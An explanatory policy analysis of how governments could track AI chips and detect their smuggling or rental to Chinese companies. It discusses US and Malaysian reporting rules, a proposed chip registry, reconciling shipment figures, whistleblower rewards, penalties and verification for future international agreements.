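Information about users will be the hardest to collect. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that his ministry did not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, but would gather them under the new requirements. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose such details and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. Tan added that colocation companies, which supply the building and power while tenants bring their own servers, may not know who the final users are.

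Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was a data-centre tenant, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. A law that required reports only from the building's owner would therefore not cover the company that knew most about the chips.

### European reports and the abandoned American ones

The European Union already collects yearly reports from data centres, mainly to improve energy efficiency. Under a regulation adopted in 2024, data centres must report if they have at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is enough for about 400 H100s in their servers. Operators report the owner, location, floor area, and electricity and water consumption to a European database. They do not list AI chips or name tenants, and the public sees only totals for each country and for the Union. National officials could still use the reports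 to find large sites that do not appear in the chip sellers' records.

The United States came close to requiring reports on AI clusters themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report large clusters, including their location and total computing power. It set an interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second for machines in one data centre with fast links between them. That is the capacity of about 50,000 H100s measured in 8-bit operations, or 100,000 measured in 16-bit operations.

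In September 2024 BIS proposed to make this a regular duty, with quarterly reports on clusters and the training of very large models. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies at first. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never adopted the rule.

The proposal would have shown which American companies had the largest clusters, which Epoch AI now works out mainly from company accounts and press reports. It would have done little about the offshore cases, because it applied only to Americans and companies in the United States. A Malaysian company renting 5,000 H100s to Alibaba would have been outside its scope and far below its threshold.

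| Duty | Who reports to whom | How often | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 743.10 | Exporter to BIS | Monthly | Declared place, recipient, its ultimate parent and known end users |
| Exclusion for recommender systems | Supplier to BIS | When relying on the exclusion | Customer and amount of computing power |
| Malaysian permit rule | Shipper to the trade ministry | 30 days before chips leave or pass through | Destination and declared end user |
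| Malaysian disclosure plan | Data centres to the government | Not yet announced | Place, operator, number of controlled chips and perhaps customers |
| EU energy reports | Operator to a European database | Yearly | Place, owner and operator of the site |
| US cluster proposal, abandoned | American companies to BIS | Quarterly | Who had a very large cluster, and where |

### How a chip registry would work

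All these duties produce reports about shipments or buildings. A chip registry would instead record each chip's holder and location, and update the record at every transfer. The designer would open an entry with the chip's serial number when it first sold the chip. At each later sale, the seller would name the buyer and the buyer would confirm receipt. The new owner would then report where it had installed the chip and any later move. The entry would be closed when the chip was destroyed.

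Requiring both parties to confirm a sale would expose a seller that invented a customer. It would not help if the buyer and seller were working together, as prosecutors say Supermicro managers and Company-1 were. Inspectors would still need to check some entries against the actual machines.

Chips already sold are a larger problem. The government could invite owners to register them, but owners of smuggled chips would not volunteer. For the first few years, therefore, the fact that a chip was missing from the registry would be weak evidence that it had been smuggled.

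Resale causes a similar problem. A car owner has a good reason to register a second-hand car, because the police can stop one with the wrong plates, but buyers of second-hand chips face no similar check. Nvidia could give them a reason to register by refusing repairs and software updates for chips registered to somebody else. This would inconvenience honest buyers whose sellers had forgotten to file, and smugglers can find other repairers, but it would reduce the value of unregistered chips.

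An owner could also remove a chip from the registry by claiming it had broken. Such claims are hard to dismiss because AI chips often fail. Meta reported that a cluster of 16,384 H100s had more than 200 faults in its chips or their memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model. At that rate, the cluster would lose about 9 per cent of its chips a year if every fault destroyed one, but many faults can be repaired. An owner of 80,000 chips could therefore plausibly claim thousands of failures a year. The registry should ask for the broken chip, or for confirmation that the manufacturer or a recycler has received it.

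Even an accurate registry would show only who held each chip and where. It would also need regular reports on tenants to show who used the chips.

### Comparing shipments with declarations

Officials can learn more by comparing reports from different sources. In a hypothetical example, sellers report shipping 100,000 H100s to a country, and data centres there declare 80,000 installed. The companies explain most of the difference, and inspectors check their explanations.

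| Explanation | Chips claimed | Chips confirmed | How inspectors confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | 6,000 | 6,000 | Carriers' records, then arrival at the site |
| In storage | 5,000 | 3,500 | Visits and tests on a sample |
| Failed | 2,000 | 1,200 | Chips returned to the manufacturer |
| Resold abroad | 5,000 | 4,000 | Export permits and the buyers' own reports |
| Total | 18,000 | 14,700 | |

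If officials believed the companies, only 2,000 chips would be missing. On the evidence, the number is 5,300.

It rises again if some of the installed chips came from somewhere else. Suppose that 3,000 of the 80,000 were bought second-hand abroad and were never among the 100,000 that sellers reported. Only 77,000 of the reported chips are then installed, and the number missing is

100,000 − 77,000 − 14,700 = 8,300.

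Officials who compared only the totals would not notice these 3,000 chips, because an equal number of other chips are missing. They could find the 3,000 by comparing serial numbers, which is a good reason to add serial numbers to both the American and the Malaysian forms.

Officials can also check claims about transit against the rate of shipment. If sellers ship 8,000 chips a month and delivery takes three-quarters of a month, about 6,000 should be on the way at any time. If the companies claim 15,000, or still list the same serial numbers as in transit three months later, officials should ask why.

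The 8,300 missing chips have about eleven times the computing power at which the November rule starts to require a licence. The country's electricity records would probably not reveal their absence. They would use about 12 megawatts, compared with 120 for the 80,000 declared chips, and ordinary variation in server use could easily exceed 12 megawatts. The discrepancy would not show that the chips were in China, since some owners may have kept bad records, but officials would have a list of particular chips to look for and would know which companies received them.

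### What investigators can obtain

Investigators can go beyond what companies choose to report by using subpoenas to obtain the seller's emails, the forwarder's instructions and the bank's records. In the Hsu case, payments pointed to backers with ties to China, while a registry would have shown only Hsu's company as the buyer.

An American subpoena is much less useful against a company whose records and staff are all in Malaysia or China. Information from a criminal investigation can also be hard to share with other officials. Evidence given to a grand jury is generally secret, and prosecutors usually need a court's permission to pass it to colleagues for an administrative decision, such as whether to grant a licence.

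BIS's licence files are another source. Applicants for AI chip licences must submit a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods, according to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order. If the buyer later declares more chips than its licences allow, it must have obtained some of them another way, perhaps lawfully. Until November 2026 BIS had no such files for most sales to Malaysia, because those sales did not need a licence.

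The January 2026 rule on sales to China creates records indirectly, because approved chips have to leave from the United States and go through American export procedures. According to the Federal Register, BIS reviews exports of H200s from the United States case by case but still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries.

Plea agreements can establish facts that researchers otherwise have to estimate. A defendant who pleads guilty usually accepts a written account of the crime and may agree to help investigators. If Ting-Wei Sun can say how many of Company-1's servers went to China, Epoch AI could replace its assumed range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion with a narrower one. His account would not reveal schemes that nobody has detected.

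Whistleblowers could help enforce export controls. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay people 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their information leads to a large export fine, and would protect them from retaliation. On a fine of $100 million, a technician or accountant could receive $10 million to $30 million, enough to compete with what smugglers might pay.

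The weakness of this scheme is that the government has to collect a fine before it can pay a reward. The scheme would work best against large companies with American assets. Somebody who reported a front company with no assets might receive little, even if the tip stopped hundreds of servers from being diverted. Congress could fix this by authorizing a smaller, fixed reward for tips that lead to a seizure.

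Tips could also give the first rough measurement of the detection rate, the most uncertain number in the smuggling estimates. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose that investigators already know of 12 smuggling schemes, and informants who have not heard of those investigations report 20, of which 5 are among the 12. The estimated total is

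12 × 20 ÷ 5 = 48 schemes,

so investigators had found about a quarter of them. The method assumes that the two lists are independent and that every scheme is equally easy to find. In reality, a huge scheme is more likely to be on both lists, which would make the estimated total too low. Still, this would be better evidence than an analogy with tax evasion.

### Cases in Singapore and Malaysia

Host governments can question people and search offices that American agents cannot reach. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use Dell and Supermicro servers. The transactions were worth about $390 million. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone to Malaysia but that his government did not know whether that was their final destination.

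Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but lying to a supplier can be a crime there whatever American law requires. A fraud case also helps find the end user, because prosecutors have to establish what the buyer told the supplier and why it was false, though they don't have to trace the servers to their final destination.

In Malaysia, the permit rule determines what officials can investigate. On 12 November 2026, Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law would apply if the company had bought GPUs for its own data centres. The next day, his ministry said it was working with customs officers to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Later that month, Johari said checks were continuing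 and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

These statements can be reconciled. Renting chips to Alibaba inside Malaysia broke no Malaysian law that Johari could identify, but exporting them without a permit after July 2025 could be a crime. Customs records might therefore establish whether the chips left Malaysia, but the investigation did not cover who used them.

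The landlord's role is also in dispute. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL. YTL Power said reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue". It said it supplied space, power, cooling and connections in compliance with Malaysian law and US trade controls. Both accounts could be accurate, since a tenant's customer can use chips remotely without anyone transferring the hardware.

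Johari has also called on Nvidia to be open about its buyers so that Malaysia can enforce its rules. Nvidia and the server makers know what they shipped and Malaysia can find out what arrived, so the comparison in the earlier example requires information from both sides.

### Penalties and BIS's budget

A person who wilfully breaks US export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Without a criminal trial, BIS can impose civil penalties of up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting. For the 27 servers in the Lui case, worth about $7.6 million, the maximum civil penalty would be about $15 million.

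A company that knowingly breaks Malaysia's permit rule can be fined up to 20 million ringgit (roughly $5 million), according to MITI. That is the price of about 17 H100 servers, so the fine would hardly deter a company moving hundreds of them. Prison terms of up to ten years for individuals are probably a stronger deterrent.

Large penalties also encourage companies to disclose violations, because BIS is more lenient with those that come forward. Many may still hesitate to report past sales that broke BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, since they would be admitting to a violation that a court might not recognise. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing. BIS would learn more about existing rentals if it promised not to punish companies for arrangements that its earlier advice appeared to allow.

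Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. This money has to cover every product that BIS controls, not only chips. Even the 2026 budget is less than half the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China over a few weeks in the Supermicro case. More reports will not help much if specialists have to search them by hand, as auditors found them doing with shipping records. A shared database that automatically compared exporters' reports, licences and site visit results might find more missing chips than several extra inspectors would.

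### Whether stricter rules reveal more

Whether the November rule uncovers more rentals than it drives into hiding depends mainly on how many licences BIS grants.

Suppose Chinese companies rent 100 units of computing power abroad and BIS knows who uses 10 of them. If BIS grants licences fairly readily, perhaps 50 units become licensed, 20 continue to be rented in secret and 30 are no longer rented. BIS then knows who uses 50 of the 70 units still rented. If it refuses nearly all applicants, perhaps 10 units become licensed, 40 continue in secret and 50 are no longer rented. BIS still knows who uses only 10 units, and the other 40 are now deliberately hidden. But Chinese companies have also lost half of their rented computing power, which may matter more to officials than knowing who uses the rest.

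The Malaysian evidence favours stricter rules, at least as a starting point. Large rentals had gone on there for years without the trade ministry learning who the Chinese customers were, so officials had little knowledge to lose under stricter rules.

Nvidia's response suggests how companies may adapt. According to The Vanguard USA, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business. To apply such a limit, each partner has to work out which of its customers are Chinese, even if nobody reports this to a government. The limit also looks designed for BIS's older test, which applies when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre. It does not ensure compliance with the newer test. A single Chinese company renting 49 per cent of a site with 10,000 H100s would still have more than six times the newer test's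 threshold.

The first real test will come on 17 February 2027, when existing providers need licences for their large Chinese customers. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were using about a million H100-equivalents abroad around the end of 2025. If the applications covered only 300,000, the companies using the rest would have stopped renting, stayed below the threshold, disguised themselves or ignored the rule. Electricity records could help BIS tell these possibilities apart. When a customer with thousands of chips leaves, the data centre's consumption should fall until somebody else starts using the chips. If an operator says its main Chinese tenant has left but consumption never drops, BIS or the host government should ask for the new tenant's name and contract date.

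### Records for a future agreement

Chip records could also help governments verify international agreements on AI. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check that countries are following limits on training large models. Chips would occasionally save traces of the models they were training, and developers would keep enough information about each training run for inspectors to check what had produced those traces. A government could evade these checks by using chips that inspectors didn't know about, so the proposal also includes monitoring the supply chain to prevent anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips.

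Scher and Thiergart recommend chip tracking for a similar reason. If two countries agreed to declare all their AI chips, each would need to check that the other's list was complete. Inspectors can confirm that the chips on a list exist, but finding any that were left off requires an independent count, and production and sales records are the best place to start.

Nuclear inspectors had to do something like this in South Africa, which built several nuclear weapons in secret and later dismantled them. After the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked its declared stock of enriched uranium against years of operating records from its enrichment plants. The records were good and the government cooperated. Inspectors of AI chips would have a much harder job if the relevant sales records had never existed or the resellers had closed.

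Waiting makes this harder because chip sales are growing so fast. Suppose the world had 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 30 million of them sold that year, and annual sales kept growing 2.5 times a year. Manufacturers would then sell 75 million in 2027. If tracking began at the start of 2027, 50 million would be untracked, and if it began a year later, 125 million would be. Growth may well slow, but each year's delay would still add many chips whose history inspectors would have to reconstruct.

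American records would cover only some of these chips, so an agreement would also need production records from Chinese manufacturers. China is unlikely to give them to an American agency, so each country might keep its own registry and let inspectors compare the two registries only after an agreement.

The countries could prevent later tampering without revealing their registries in the meantime. A computer can turn a file into a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anybody alters the file. If each government published the hash of its registry every month, inspectors could later confirm that the lists they received were unaltered. The hashes would not show that the entries were true, but a government would have to decide what to conceal years before it knew which records inspectors would compare.

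### Cost, secrecy and sovereignty

Companies object to the cost of reporting. The monthly reports should be cheap, since an exporter already knows what it sold and to whom. Investigating a data centre's customers is more expensive, and small operators have fewer staff to do it. A registry could limit the burden by covering only data-centre chips. If we assume that registering and occasionally checking an H100 costs $50, that is 0.2 per cent of the chip's $25,000 price. Even if it cost ten times as much, it would add only 2 per cent.

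Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because rivals could learn a great deal from a list of a developer's chips and their locations. For this reason, MBSB's Tan wants Malaysia to set up a secure and confidential way of reporting. The European practice of publishing only national totals protects individual companies but prevents outside researchers from checking the data. A central registry would attract spies and thieves even if the government never published it. Officials could reduce the risk by storing ownership records separately from exact addresses and recording who looks at either. They could not eliminate the risk, so they should collect only what they intend to use.

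Privacy is a weaker objection to a chip registry than to most other registries. Companies own nearly all large clusters, and a rule that applies only above several hundred H100s does not require the names of ordinary cloud users. Some personal information is unavoidable, such as the identity of a beneficial owner, but none of the reports described above requires the contents of a customer's files or questions.

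Host countries may see demands for their data-centre records as an intrusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added to the pressure by warning that it could lower the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion. Johari offered a compromise, saying that American authorities needing confirmation could "always check with the government". Malaysia would keep the records and answer specific questions about them. This would respect its authority over its own companies, but BIS would have to trust the answers. BIS could test the records without taking possession of them if it had a standing right to choose a few serial numbers at random and see the matching servers, accompanied by Malaysian officials.
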